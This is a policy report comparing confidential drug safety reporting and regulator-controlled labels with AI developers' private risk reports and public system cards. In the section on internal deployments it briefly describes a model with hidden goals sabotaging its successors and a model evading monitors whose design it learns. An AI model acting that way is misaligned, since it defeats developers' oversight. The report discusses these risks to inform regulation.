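# Confidential Drug Safety Reports and Public Labels as a Model for AI Developers' Private Reports and System Cards

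## Drug safety reports, drug labels and AI system cards: the background

Pharmacovigilance means collecting and assessing evidence about harm from medicines, mainly after they go on sale. Much of it relies on two kinds of document. Drug companies send regulators detailed, confidential safety reports. Doctors and patients see the label, which is the official public text on a drug's uses, risks and warnings, and the regulator controls its content.

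Lawmakers have begun to create a similar split for artificial intelligence. Under laws in California and New York and a code of practice in the European Union, the companies that make the most powerful AI models send certain risk assessments and incident reports privately to public bodies. The public gets the system card, a document published with a model that describes the model's abilities, safety tests and safeguards.

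### Why regulators watch drugs after approval

A company has to test a new drug on people before selling it, but trials generally enrol no more than 3,000 participants, according to Balendran, Benchoufi and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmovigilance, lessons from pharmacovigilance*. Suppose a drug causes liver failure in one patient in 10,000. A trial that gives it to 3,000 people has about a 26% chance of producing even one case (1 − 0.9999³⁰⁰⁰). The trial would need about 30,000 people for a 95% chance, and a single case would still prove little, since the patient might have fallen ill anyway. If ten million people then take the drug, about a thousand will suffer liver failure.

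Trials are also short, and they tend to leave out the people most likely to be harmed: the old, the very young, patients with several illnesses, and patients taking other medicines. Once the drug is on sale, all these groups take it, at doses and for lengths of time that nobody tested. The regulator therefore approves drugs on incomplete evidence and needs a way to gather the rest.

In drug safety, an adverse event is any harm that follows the use of a drug, whatever the cause. An adverse reaction is a harm that someone suspects the drug of causing. A spontaneous report is a report of a suspected reaction that a doctor, pharmacist or patient sends in outside any study. Several such reports about the same drug and harm may amount to a signal, which is enough evidence of a new or changed link between the two to justify investigating it.

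A signal does not by itself prove that a drug caused the harm. As Balendran and colleagues explain, investigators may check whether the harm goes away when the patient stops the drug, or comes back when the patient takes it again. They also look for other medicines that could explain the harm, then grade the link on a scale from "certain" to "unassessable".

### Thalidomide and the duty to report

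In 1937, more than 100 people in the United States died after taking Elixir Sulfanilamide, a medicine that had reached the market without any safety testing. Congress responded with the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act of 1938, which required manufacturers to produce evidence of safety before marketing a drug (Gailmard, Spence and colleagues, 2025, *Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns*). The Act did much less about what manufacturers learned after a drug went on sale.

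Doctors gave thalidomide as a sedative and for morning sickness. It went on sale in Germany in the late 1950s and was sold in more than 50 countries within a few years. It harmed an estimated 12,000 infants, 40% of whom died, according to *Pharmacovigilance and bioethics*. The United States largely escaped the harm because Frances Kelsey, a reviewer at the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), thought the safety data were insufficient and withheld approval.

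In the countries that had approved thalidomide, individual doctors raised the alarm. William McBride, an Australian obstetrician, wrote to *The Lancet* in 1961 to suggest that the drug was linked to malformations in babies. He was seeing them in about 20% of babies whose mothers had taken thalidomide in pregnancy, compared with a normal rate of about 1.5%. In Germany, Dr. Lenz raised the same suspicion at a paediatric convention. *An historical overview over Pharmacovigilance* points out that McBride's letter already had every element of a spontaneous report. After thalidomide, such reporting became organised and regulated.

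This was an unreliable way to discover the harm, because it depended on one doctor seeing enough cases to notice a pattern and on a journal printing a letter. A company that sells a drug in dozens of countries is much better placed to notice a pattern, but it has strong commercial reasons not to hurry.

In 1962 Congress passed the Kefauver-Harris Amendments, which required drug companies to report adverse reactions to the FDA and to prove that their drugs worked. Although Kelsey had protected Americans at the approval stage, before any sale, the law also strengthened monitoring after drugs went on sale. In 1963 the World Health Assembly called for countries to share information on adverse reactions quickly. The international monitoring programme that grew out of that resolution now has a database of more than 28 million reports, according to *A Qualitative Study of Stakeholders’ Views on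 Pharmacovigilance System, Policy, and Coordination*. In the United States, manufacturers still have a duty to report. Doctors and patients may report through an FDA programme called MedWatch, but are not required to.

### The confidential file and the public label

Drug companies send regulators two main kinds of safety report. An expedited report covers a single serious event and is due within days. A periodic safety report is a scheduled review of all the safety evidence on a product.

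The label is much shorter. In Europe it comes in one version for doctors and another, in plainer language, for patients. The doctors' version sorts side effects into standard frequency bands, from very common (at least one user in ten) to very rare (fewer than one in 10,000), and gives separate figures for groups such as children or people with kidney disease. The liver failure imagined above would just qualify as "rare".

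The FDA links confidential drug safety reports and public labels because it receives the private evidence and also has authority over the public text. AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024) describes drug developers handing over "troves of internal documentation which the FDA reformats for the public", though "reformats" understates the agency's power.

The private reports are not completely closed to the public either. The FDA publishes data from its adverse event reports, known as FAERS, and outside researchers search it for links between drugs and adverse events that the agency may have missed. Gailmard and colleagues surveyed 11 reporting systems in medicine, transport, cybersecurity and other fields and found that all of them gave the public some access, if only to summaries or anonymised reports.

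### System cards and private AI reports

The case for monitoring AI models after release resembles the case for monitoring drugs. Lindsey Gailmard, Drew Spence and Daniel Ho argue in Stanford HAI's *Adverse Event Reporting for AI* (2025) that testing before release cannot fully anticipate how a model will behave in real use, and that models have repeatedly surprised even their developers after release.

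In AI, the public document came before the confidential report. According to *Blueprints of Trust* (2025), researchers proposed "model cards" in 2018, and Meta later argued for describing whole systems because risk arises from the interaction of data, model and product. Developers now use "model card" and "system card" to mean much the same thing. *What's documented in AI?* (2024) traces the original idea partly to nutrition labels on food and partly to the datasheets that accompany electronic components. No outside authority controlled the wording at the start, and developers still write the cards themselves.

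The private documents are newer. California's law, *SB 53*, applies to frontier developers, companies that train models above a set threshold of computing power. The largest must confidentially submit a periodic internal-use summary, which covers the risk of catastrophe from the developer's own use of its models. They must also report critical safety incidents, a narrow class of events. The law exempts both kinds of report from California's public records act. New York has a similar requirement, and companies that sign the EU's code send the European AI Office a safety and security report called a Model Report. These requirements overlap enough that IAPS's *Risk Reporting for Developers’ Internal AI Model Use* sets out one standard for internal-use reports meant to satisfy all three regimes.

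### Who has compared the two

For a long time, people who invoked the FDA in debates about AI were thinking of its approval power. The AI Now Institute collected examples of this. In "An FDA for Algorithms", the legal scholar Andrew Tutt likened complex drugs to black-box algorithms. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, told a Senate subcommittee that a new agency should license the most capable models. Adam Thierer and Neil Chilson replied that the idea would lead to technological stagnation.

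The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Safe before sale* (2023) makes the fullest case for requiring FDA-style approval before AI models are sold. It draws on a literature review and interviews with 20 experts. The institute concluded that foundation models, the general-purpose models behind products such as ChatGPT, are at least as complex as the FDA's highest-risk class of medical devices, and more novel. It recommended approval before sale and disclosure of incidents and near misses afterwards. However, it compared the models mainly with devices, which are regulated differently from drugs.

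AI Now examined the FDA model the following year and was more doubtful of it. It took no position on whether AI needs its own agency. It argued that FDA-style review suits a particular application better than a general-purpose model, because nobody can list in advance all the harms such a model might cause. It also found that the FDA's power drops sharply once a product is on the market. This finding matters more for comparing reporting systems, since most of the reporting happens after that point.

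Other authors have adapted drug safety reporting to AI without adopting premarket approval. In 2021 the medical informatics researcher Peter Embi coined "algorithmovigilance" for the monitoring of algorithms in health care. Balendran and colleagues later compared drug and AI safety monitoring practice by practice. They proposed that hospitals, patients and developers file case reports on AI errors, with sensitive data going to private databases. Reports similar to periodic drug safety reports would update the evidence on each system, and a document modelled on the drug label would list known harms by seriousness and frequency.

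This paper is the closest direct comparison, but it deals with AI in medicine, where there is a patient and usually a defined task. It notes that an AI system's performance depends on the workflow and software around it as well as on the patient, and that developers can change a system far more easily than a manufacturer can change a drug. It proposes a private record alongside a public document but does not say who would check one against the other.

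The drug precedent entered the debate over frontier models mainly through California. In June 2025 a working group commissioned by the governor published *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which proposed that government collect reports of adverse events from AI and cited FAERS, MedWatch and the American vaccine reporting system as examples. Developers would have to report a tightly defined set of harms, while users could report voluntarily. Reports could be confidential, to protect proprietary information, and agencies might pass anonymised findings to other companies. SB 53 followed within months and largely adopted the group's recommendations, according to Inside Global Tech's *California Governor Signs Landmark AI Safety Legislation* (2025).

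Bommasani and colleagues also warned that compliance can be low even where reporting is mandatory, citing vaccine reactions as an example. They expected such systems to work better for risks that companies share an interest in reporting, or where the law gives some protection to those who report.

Gailmard and colleagues, several of whom had worked on the California report, developed the proposal at greater length. They noted that an adverse event report starts from an actual event, which limits the company's discretion over what to tell the regulator, while a periodic report in which a firm assesses its own risks leaves that discretion intact. Drug regulators collect both kinds. The internal-use summary in the later California and New York laws is a periodic self-assessment, and the incident reports that might balance it cover only a few kinds of event. *A pragmatic classification framework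 for AI incident monitoring* (2026), which also cites pharmacovigilance as a precedent, describes mandatory AI incident reporting in general as narrow and fragmented.

The proposal most similar to the drug arrangement was developed almost independently of it. It comes from *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026), which considers models that developers use internally for jobs such as AI research, generating training data or testing other models. These uses can be dangerous well before any public release. A model with unintended goals and access to the training process could sabotage its successors, and outsiders would have little way of knowing.

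The paper lists what developers should disclose about such models' capabilities and uses, the safeguards around them and the company's internal governance. It proposes a high-level report for the public, redacted where necessary, and a detailed one for regulators and trusted evaluators. For instance, a developer might tell the public that its models write code and generate training data, but tell only the regulator which training pipelines they work in and how long they run without supervision. It could publicly describe how it trains a model to behave well but keep the design of its monitoring private, because an adversary, or the model itself, could use that knowledge to evade the monitor. Developers would report every 90 days, or sooner if their use of their models changed significantly.

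For now, Charnock and colleagues let developers decide which facts go in which report. They suggest that a company could save effort by basing its public report on the confidential quarterly one, with sensitive material removed. The public report would then relate to the confidential one much as a drug's label relates to its safety file, except that the company would decide what to remove.

Their only source in drug law is an FDA rule on trade secrets and confidential commercial information, which they cite to support redaction. They draw on financial regulators and an information-security standard for handling documents securely. They do not discuss periodic safety reports, labels, or how much harm the drug system misses.

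They concede that outsiders may find a private report hard to verify, and that a developer could understate its risks. They think the incentive to mislead is weak, because the law also requires large developers to publish a safety framework and because the written record could be used against a company whose claims later proved false. But the record only helps if someone later learns the truth another way. Charnock and colleagues point to outside evaluation as one way, noting that METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, has since assessed the most capable internal models of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, with access from the companies.

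None of this work settles whether a private report and a public document can do for AI what the confidential file and the label do for medicines, when no regulator controls the public text and the secrets are of a different kind. Nor does it work out what follows from harms that are never reported. The under-reporting rate is the share of harms known to have occurred that never reached the reporting system. For drug reactions, the most cited estimate is 94%, even though company reporting has been compulsory since the 1960s. If AI reporting misses harm on a similar scale, what can a regulator still learn from the private reports, and how far should anyone rely on the public system cards?

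## What drug companies report to regulators in confidence

Suppose a 58-year-old woman starts a new arthritis drug and is hospitalized with liver failure three weeks later. Her doctor suspects the drug and mentions the case to one of the manufacturer's sales representatives. The label warns of raised liver enzymes and hepatitis, but not of liver failure. The manufacturer must now determine whether it has to report the case, how soon, and what to send.

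### One suspected reaction

A valid report needs at least a suspected reaction, a suspect drug, an identifiable patient and an identifiable reporter. These minimum criteria come from the International Council for Harmonisation (ICH), through which regulators in the United States, Europe, Japan and elsewhere agree on common rules. The current text, the European Medicines Agency's *ICH E2D(R1) Guideline on post-approval safety data* (2025), took effect in the EU in March 2026.

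To treat a patient and a reporter as "identifiable", the company needs only enough information to show that both are real people. An age, a sex or a set of initials is enough for the patient, and the reporter can stay anonymous. A doctor's statement that "a few patients" had liver trouble is not yet a reportable case, and a username on a patient forum does not count as an identifiable person. The company should follow up until it can tie the reaction to a particular person. This requirement keeps out duplicates and invented cases, but it also means that a vague report of many injuries can count for less than a precise report of one.

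The reporting period starts on day zero, the day when anyone working for the company, including a contractor, has enough information to meet the criteria, even if the safety department hears about it later. In the woman's case, the sales representative already has all four facts, so the period has started.

The company then decides whether the reaction is serious. A reaction is serious if it results in death, puts the patient at immediate risk of death, leads to a hospital admission or prolongs one, or causes lasting disability or a birth defect. Other events can also count as serious on medical judgement, such as convulsions that a doctor treats without admitting the patient. The woman went into hospital, so her reaction counts as serious.

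The company also checks whether the label already lists the reaction. Under the American regulation, eCFR's *Postmarketing reporting of adverse drug experiences*, the death of liver tissue is "unexpected" if the label mentions only raised liver enzymes or hepatitis, because it is more severe. An event more specific than the label's wording is also unexpected, so a company cannot write one broad warning and treat every reaction it covers as expected. The ICH guideline adds that a death is unexpected unless the label specifically mentions a fatal outcome, and that a company in doubt should treat the reaction as unexpected.

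The public label affects how fast private information reaches the regulator. Once the label mentions liver failure, the next such case counts as expected, and in the United States the company can wait to report it until the periodic safety report.

Neither test depends on whether the drug caused the harm. When a doctor or patient reports an event unprompted, the rules treat the report itself as a suspicion, and the company cannot withhold it even if it believes something else caused the harm. When the company has sought the information itself, for instance in a study, it must report an event only if there is a reasonable possibility that the drug was responsible. Under the ICH guideline, either the reporter or the company can make that judgement, while the American rule on studies depends on the company's conclusion.

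The company sends an individual case safety report. It identifies the patient by a code and gives the patient's age, sex and weight, the dose and dates of treatment, any other medicines, the drug's lot number, relevant test results and the outcome. It also records whether the reaction eased when the patient stopped the drug and whether it returned when they took it again. A short narrative describes the medical events in chronological order.

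Free text is hard to count, since one doctor may write "liver failure" and another "hepatic failure". Companies keep the reporter's own words but also code the event in a standard vocabulary, usually the Medical Dictionary for Regulatory Activities (MedDRA). MedDRA arranges terms in levels, with the preferred term "hepatic failure" falling within a broad class of liver and bile-duct disorders. Coders still have to choose between terms, and if they spread similar cases over several preferred terms, each count can look small. Analysts therefore often search for related terms together.

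Because the woman's reaction is both serious and unexpected, the company must send an expedited report as soon as possible, and within 15 calendar days at the latest. The American rule covers both foreign and domestic cases, and requires the company to investigate each one promptly and send any new information within 15 days of receiving it. If the label already lists a serious reaction, American companies include it in the periodic safety report instead. EU law allows 15 days for all serious suspected reactions, whether or not the label lists them, and 90 days for non-serious ones that occur in the EU.

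Some important evidence does not concern any one patient. If an animal study suggests that a drug causes cancer, for example, the company should, under the ICH guideline, tell regulators as soon as possible, separately from its case reports.

Under the American regulation, a report is also not necessarily an admission that the drug caused harm, and the company may deny that it did. Companies face lawsuits over injuries, so without this protection their lawyers would have a reason to resist every report.

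### Inside the periodic safety report

A regulator cannot learn from one case how common liver failure is among the drug's users, or whether the drug is still worth taking. Companies address those questions in a periodic safety report. EMA's *ICH guideline E2C (R2) on periodic benefit-risk evaluation report (PBRER)* (2013) sets out the report's international format. The EU uses this format but still calls the document a periodic safety update report, or PSUR. Under the guideline, companies may not wait for this report to first notify regulators about a significant finding.

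Each report covers what the company has learned since the last report, up to a data cut-off date. It compares this with everything known since the drug was first approved anywhere in the world.

A regulator can't make sense of 40 cases of liver failure without knowing roughly how many people took the drug. The company estimates this number and, where possible, breaks it down by age, sex, dose, region and the condition treated. Under the guideline, the estimate should preferably be a number of patients. If the company has no such number, it can use days of treatment or prescriptions, and only as a last resort the quantity sold.

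Sales figures are a poor substitute for data on how many patients took a drug and for how long. A company that has sold 73 million once-a-day tablets has supplied 200,000 years of treatment, but that could mean 200,000 people taking the drug for a year or 2.4 million taking it for a month. If the drug harms the liver only after six months of use, there would be no cases among the 2.4 million short-term users. The guideline therefore asks companies to explain how they made their estimates and what the limitations are.

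After the exposure data, the report gives counts of adverse events and reactions. For a drug on the market, one table combines spontaneous reports with serious reactions from studies. It shows new and cumulative counts side by side, sorted by the part of the body affected. A separate table for clinical trials includes every serious adverse event, even among patients who received a placebo, because comparing groups is more informative than judging the cause of each case. The company may not unblind a trial just to fill in the table. It leaves interpretation of these tables for later in the report.

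The company then lists its signals. An entry for liver failure would give the date the company became aware of the signal, where it came from, the main evidence, and what the company has done or plans to do. A regulator can use the date to work out how long the company waited. After evaluating a signal, the company closes it as refuted, as a potential risk, or as an identified risk, and has to explain why. New evidence can reopen a refuted signal.

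For each important risk, the company describes how often the harm occurs, how certain the estimate is, which patients are most vulnerable, and whether doctors can prevent or reverse the harm. It must also list important gaps in knowledge, such as a lack of data on pregnant women.

The last major part weighs benefits against risks, separately for each approved use. Patients might accept a risk of liver failure from a drug for a deadly cancer, but that risk would be hard to accept from one for mild joint pain. The company has to identify the most important benefits and risks and explain how it weighed them, but the guideline does not impose a formula. The company also uses this part to propose any label changes or other actions that the evidence warrants.

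All of this is the company's assessment of its own product, with the discretion that Gailmard and colleagues warned about. The company decides when to call a signal refuted, and the guideline lets it adjust the level of detail to how important it considers a risk. But the regulator can check the report against the individual case reports it already holds, lists of particular reactions that it can request, and any reports it has from other companies that sell the same substance.

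### American and European schedules

The United States and the EU ask for periodic safety reports at different intervals, and by default they ask for different things.

| | United States | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| Standard frequency | Every quarter for three years after approval, then every year | Every six months for two years, every year for the next two, then every three years |
| Deadline | 30 days after the quarter ends, or 60 days after the anniversary of approval | 70 days after the data cut-off, or 90 days if the report covers more than a year |
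| Individual cases | A case report for every event not already sent as an expedited report | Case narratives only where the analysis needs them |
| Reactions abroad | Mostly excluded, apart from those in expedited reports | Included |

The American format is closer to a regular batch of case reports with a summary. It includes an analysis of the expedited reports and a history of any action the company took in response, but it does not require the full weighing of benefit and risk. Companies that already write the international report for other countries can ask the FDA for a waiver to send that instead (FDA, 2022).

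In Europe, the EMA publishes a list of active substances with the dates on which reports are due. EMA's *Introductory cover note to the List of European Union reference dates* (2019) explains that this list is legally binding and overrides the standard schedule. Regulators can ask for more frequent reports on a substance that worries them and less frequent reports on one they know well. Most makers of generic drugs do not have to send routine reports unless the list requires them.

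The list also requires companies that sell the same substance to report at the same time, so that one assessment can cover all their products, even if different national authorities approved them. The EMA's safety committee, the Pharmacovigilance Risk Assessment Committee (PRAC), is responsible for the assessment. Under the timetable in EMA's *Periodic safety update reports (PSURs)*, one committee member, or one member state if the drugs have only national approvals, writes a preliminary assessment by day 60. The companies and the rest of the committee comment by day 90. An updated assessment may follow by day 105, and PRAC adopts its recommendation by day 120.

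If PRAC recommends leaving the approvals as they are, the procedure ends. If it recommends changing, suspending or revoking them, the recommendation goes to a second committee, which has until day 134. If the law also requires a European Commission decision, that can take another 67 days. The outcome binds every company in the procedure, throughout the EU.

This spares more than two dozen national authorities from each assessing the same evidence and perhaps reaching different conclusions. It is also slow. If each stage takes its full time, a six-month report reaches a Commission decision about nine months after its data cut-off (70 + 134 + 67 = 271 days), when its oldest cases are well over a year old. Expedited reports and continuous searches for signals therefore have to catch anything urgent.

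### How regulators search for signals

The woman's doctor has seen one case, and the company mainly sees cases involving its own drugs, but a regulator can compare one drug with thousands of others. The EU's database, EudraVigilance, holds more than 31.2 million reports on nearly 17.9 million cases, according to EMA's *2025 Annual Report on EudraVigilance* (2026). Reports outnumber cases because one case can generate several follow-up reports. The database received nearly 1.8 million reports on marketed drugs in 2025.

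A database of reactions cannot show what share of a drug's users suffer liver failure, because it contains only people who had something go wrong. In *Use of proportional reporting ratios (PRRs) for signal generation*, Evans, Waller and Davis (2001) used Britain's Yellow Card reports to develop a method that compares a drug's reports with those for other drugs. If liver failure makes up an unusually large share of the reports on one drug, it warrants investigation.

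The calculation starts with a table of four counts. Here the arthritis drug has 1,000 reports, and all other drugs together have 99,000.

| | Liver failure | Any other reaction |
|---|---|---|
| Arthritis drug | a = 30 | b = 970 |
| All other drugs | c = 300 | d = 98,700 |

The proportional reporting ratio (PRR) is:

PRR = [a/(a + b)] / [c/(c + d)]

Liver failure accounts for 30 of the arthritis drug's 1,000 reports (3%) and 300 of the 99,000 reports on other drugs (about 0.303%). Its share of reports is therefore about 9.9 times as large for the arthritis drug as for the others.

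Small numbers can produce large ratios by chance, so Evans and colleagues set minimum criteria of at least three cases, a PRR of at least 2, and a chi-squared value of at least 4. Chi-squared measures how far the counts differ from those expected if the drug and the reaction were unrelated in the database. In the example, the arthritis drug has 30 reports of liver failure, compared with an expected 3.3, and chi-squared is about 219. Some researchers also require the lower end of the 95% confidence interval to be above 1, as in *Real-World Data on Severe Cutaneous Adverse Reactions to Drugs*. The interval here is about 6.8 to 14.3, so the result meets that criterion too.

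Even so, a ratio of 9.9 does not prove that the drug causes liver failure or mean that users have 9.9 times the usual risk. The 3% is a share of reports and does not directly measure the share of patients affected. People with arthritis may also have other illnesses, or take other medicines, that can damage the liver. Publicity about a suspected danger can prompt doctors to report cases they would otherwise not have reported, and missing reports can also distort the ratio.

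The ratio also depends on reports that have nothing to do with the liver. Suppose the arthritis drug causes a lot of nausea, and patients send in 2,000 more reports about that. Liver failure then makes up 30 of 3,000 reports instead of 30 of 1,000, and the PRR drops from 9.9 to 3.3, although the drug is no safer for the liver. Reports about other drugs can also hide a problem. Suppose one older drug, well known for damaging the liver, had 1,000 reports and accounted for 200 of the 300 liver failure cases in the comparison group. Leaving that drug out would raise the original PRR from 9.9 to 29.4.

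Evans and colleagues applied their criteria to 15 newly marketed drugs and found 481 combinations of drug and reaction that met them. About 70% were already known reactions, and another 13% probably came from the patients' underlying disease. The remaining 17%, or roughly 82, needed further evaluation, which is a manageable number given the very large number of reports. The high share of known reactions is some reassurance that the method picks up real ones.

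Regulators have since adopted different statistics. The Dutch pharmacovigilance centre uses a reporting odds ratio, (a × d)/(b × c), according to *Privacy preserving data anonymization of spontaneous ADE reporting system dataset*. In the example it comes to 10.2, very close to the PRR. Several centres within the FDA use a method that lowers spuriously high ratios. If 0.05 cases are expected from the database and one is reported, the raw ratio is 20, but the adjusted score is much lower because a single report is weak evidence. This reduces the number of false positives, according to an FDA white paper on data mining.

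None of these statistics is a signal until someone has examined the cases behind it. The EMA guideline on periodic reports makes the same distinction, and notes that a signal can also come from a single well-documented case. In 2025 the EMA reviewed 1,201 potential signals in detail. PRAC assessed 60 confirmed signals that year, of which the EMA had validated 33 and national authorities 27. About 85% of the 60 drew partly on EudraVigilance data, so the database is clearly useful. But most of what the screening finds does not lead to a confirmed signal.

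In July 2025 the European Commission published a regulation that ended companies' duty to notify the authorities separately of each validated signal. The regulation also changed companies' obligations to monitor EudraVigilance, and a pilot scheme that required them to search it for selected substances has ended. Companies must still evaluate signals in their periodic safety reports and report urgent findings.

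### Inspections and penalties

A regulator cannot tell from its database that a company has left a case out, so it needs access to the company's own records. The American regulation requires companies to have written procedures for handling adverse events and to keep records of every event they know about for ten years, including raw data and correspondence. The Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act allows FDA inspectors to enter a company's premises at reasonable times and to see and copy the records. Inspectors can then compare complaints and letters from doctors with what the company submitted.

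Inspectors have never had time to check everything. Around 2000, the FDA told its inspectors that if a company had many reports, they should concentrate on the drugs most likely to have unexpected reactions.

In the EU, national authorities carry out the inspections. Each company must keep a master file describing its pharmacovigilance system and appoint a qualified person responsible for that system. In December 2025, the EMA began automatically notifying companies and other senders whether their reports met the deadlines. These notices can cover only reports that arrived, so they can't replace inspections.

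The FDA may withdraw approval of a drug if the company fails to keep the required records or make the required reports, according to the eCFR. Because withdrawal would stop all sales, it is an awkward punishment when patients depend on the drug. Failing to report is also a crime under the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. A first offence can bring up to a year in prison, or up to three years if the offender intended to defraud or mislead. In the EU, the Commission can fine a company up to 5% of its annual EU turnover for breaches involving centrally approved drugs, and member states set their own penalties for breaches involving other drugs.

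### What the law keeps confidential

The secrecy rules for drug files are narrower than one might expect. In the United States, a federal regulation (21 CFR 20.61) protects trade secrets, meaning commercially valuable formulas, processes and similar information that a company uses to make its products. It also protects commercial and financial information that businesses customarily keep private.

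With a few exceptions, Section 20.63 bars the FDA and the manufacturer from revealing who voluntarily reported an adverse event or who suffered it. The reporting regulation also bars releasing the names and locations of patients, health professionals and hospitals.

Under section 314.430, the FDA generally will not confirm that a drug application exists before approval unless the company has already made that public. After approval, the public can obtain adverse reaction reports once the agency has removed identifying details. Manufacturing methods, exact formulas, and production and sales data remain protected, although the FDA can release sales figures if they are aggregated so that they reveal nothing confidential. An outsider may therefore be able to count the reported cases of liver failure but not obtain the detailed sales data that would help show how many people took the drug.

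EU law gives the public a general right to request documents from the EMA. The agency can refuse in order to protect privacy or commercial interests, but it cannot rely on commercial interests when there is an overriding public interest in disclosure. Periodic safety reports get little protection from competitors. When several companies take part in a joint assessment, each receives the assessment report with the others' data unredacted. The EMA tells the companies that data presented according to its guidance are not commercially confidential, but they may use what they learn only for that procedure.

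In 2025, after an audit by the EU's data protection supervisor, the European Medicines Agency (EMA) issued instructions on which of patients' personal details companies and other senders must mask or leave out of case reports. The public can look up data on spontaneous reports in a separate online database, which does not include the full case narratives or the companies' periodic safety reports.

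## How confidential drug evidence reaches the label and the public

The arthritis drug from the earlier example now has 30 reports of liver failure, but its label still does not mention it. Before the label can change, the regulator has to decide whether the evidence justifies a warning and then agree on the wording with the company.

### Deciding whether the evidence is good enough

FDA staff enter a potential signal in a tracking system, then evaluate it using case reports, trials, published research and the company's periodic safety reports. They may decide to do nothing, require a label change, gather more data, or suspend or withdraw the drug, according to FDA's *New Safety Information or Potential Signals of Serious Risks*. They can also require a risk evaluation and mitigation strategy, a programme of extra safeguards such as special training for doctors who prescribe the drug.

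*A time-indexed reference standard of adverse drug reactions* reports that the FDA approves hundreds of safety-related label changes a year, based on evidence ranging from animal studies to single case histories, but has not documented how its reviewers combine this evidence to reach a decision.

European decisions give some idea of what persuades a regulator to change a label. *Characteristics of drugs safety signals that predict safety related product information update* (Insani, Pacurariu and colleagues, 2018) examined 172 signals that PRAC, the EMA's safety committee, assessed between September 2012 and May 2016. Of these, 101 led to a label change and 71 led to nothing beyond routine monitoring. The researchers excluded signals that PRAC had passed to other procedures or was still assessing.

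The odds of a label change were nearly four times as high when there was a plausible biological mechanism, and also when the drug was no more than five years old. They were about four times as high for serious harms as for non-serious ones, and almost eight times as high when at least three types of evidence, such as case reports, trials and animal studies, supported the signal. This last estimate is very uncertain (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 40) because only 20 signals had that much support.

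Unusually frequent reporting, which regulators measure with statistics like the proportional reporting ratio, made no clear difference to whether PRAC changed the label. PRAC did so for 40 of the 71 signals with unusually frequent reporting (56%) and 61 of the 101 without it (60%). All of these signals had already passed earlier screening, so the ratio may still be a good way to find signals, even though it does not help much in deciding what to do about them.

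Case reports were the only evidence behind 43% of the signals that led to a label change. But an implausible mechanism can count heavily against a signal. PRAC rejected a suspected link between brain tumours and two drugs, adalimumab and infliximab, partly because their molecules are probably too large to pass from the blood into the brain.

### The FDA's power to order a change

Until 2007, the FDA could ask a company to add a warning but had no direct power to order one. If the company refused, the agency could keep negotiating or take a drastic step such as trying to withdraw the drug's approval, which would have hurt the patients who needed it. The Food and Drug Administration Amendments Act of 2007 gave the agency the power to order warnings, as FDA's *Safety Labeling Changes* (2013) explains.

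The power covers new information about serious risks from prescription drugs. That information can come from a new analysis of existing data, so the FDA does not have to wait for more patients to be harmed. In 2018 Congress clarified that a serious risk can also arise when a drug works less well than expected.

FDA's *Safety Labeling Changes* (2025), a draft revision of the earlier guidance, sets out the timetable. If every stage takes its full time and nobody extends the discussion or appeals, it runs as follows.

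| Day | Stage |
|---|---|
| 0 | The FDA sends a letter describing the new safety information and proposing wording |
| 30 | Deadline for the company to submit a revised label or a rebuttal |
| 60 | Discussion ends |
| 75 | The FDA approves a label, accepts the rebuttal or orders a change |
| 90 | Deadline for the company to submit the label that the FDA ordered |
| 105 | The FDA has normally approved that label |

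A company that accepts the proposed wording can finish much sooner. If it wants different wording, it has to wait for the FDA's approval. If it sends nothing within 30 days, it loses its right to a discussion and the FDA can issue an order immediately. The company then has five days to appeal.

A company that defies an FDA order faces fines of up to $250,000 per violation and $1 million per proceeding, which is very little compared with the sales of a successful drug. The more serious threat is that the company can no longer lawfully ship the drug between states, and the FDA can seek to seize stock or obtain an injunction.

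The FDA expects to order label changes only rarely, and most changes come out of negotiation with the company. But the FDA has the confidential file when it negotiates. Suppose the maker of the arthritis drug argues that the patients with liver failure were all heavy drinkers. The FDA can check the case reports, ask for the missing medical histories, and compare the argument with the company's last periodic safety report. If the FDA is still unconvinced, it can order a label change and dictate the wording.

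The FDA can use one company's confidential data to change another company's label. When a risk affects several similar drugs, the FDA writes to all their makers on the same day and tries to agree on common wording. It normally identifies the source of the new information in each letter, but not if the source is another company's confidential data. A company may therefore have to add a warning without seeing all the evidence for it. PhRMA, the trade association for large drug companies, has objected that its members could also end up with wording drafted by their competitors, according to RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists.

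Generic drug makers usually update their labels to match the brand-name drug's. After the FDA approves a new label for the brand-name drug, it notifies the generic makers, who have 30 days to submit the same change.

The FDA cannot use this power for non-serious risks or non-prescription drugs. For a new but minor side effect, the company can propose a label change through the ordinary procedure.

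### Warnings that a company adds itself

A company with new evidence of a risk can strengthen a drug's warning without waiting for a letter from the FDA. It sends the agency a "changes being effected" supplement and can distribute the drug with the new warning as soon as the agency receives the supplement. The FDA reviews the change afterwards and may reject it.

Most other important label changes need approval first. The exception lets a company warn people quickly, but not weaken a warning or promote a new use without approval. The FDA therefore keeps control of the text, while the company remains partly responsible for it. In *Wyeth v. Levine* (2009), the US Supreme Court ruled that a patient could sue over an inadequate warning even though the FDA had approved the label, reasoning that the manufacturer could have used this exception to strengthen the warning on its own. FDA approval of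 the public label does not by itself excuse a company that has unfavorable safety evidence in its private files.

### Boxed warnings

The boxed warning, the most prominent warning on an American drug label, appears inside a border at the top of the prescribing information. The FDA reserves it mainly for risks of death or serious injury. Later sections cover who should not take the drug, warnings and precautions, and adverse reactions. Moving a harm from the adverse reactions section to the boxed warning can change how doctors use a drug, even if they already knew about the harm.

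Elevidys, a gene therapy for the muscle-wasting disease Duchenne muscular dystrophy, shows that a treatment's warnings and approved use can change in the same month. The FDA's list of potential signals for July to September 2025 included blood clots in the veins of the intestine following liver injury from the treatment. In November 2025, the label's warnings and adverse reactions sections gained a description of these life-threatening clots. That month the FDA also announced a boxed warning about serious liver injury and acute liver failure, and restricted the treatment to patients who could still walk.

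This was unusually quick. By 18 December, only one of the other 12 entries on the same list had led to a new label, which warned that the antifungal drug Rezzayo can cause allergic reactions, including anaphylaxis. The FDA was still evaluating the remaining 11, although it had already issued public safety communications about two of them.

### The European procedure

In the EU, a signal goes to PRAC once the committee member or country responsible for the drug has confirmed it. PRAC can recommend new label wording, ask for more data, or leave the drug under routine monitoring. Larger questions go to a referral, a formal EU-wide review.

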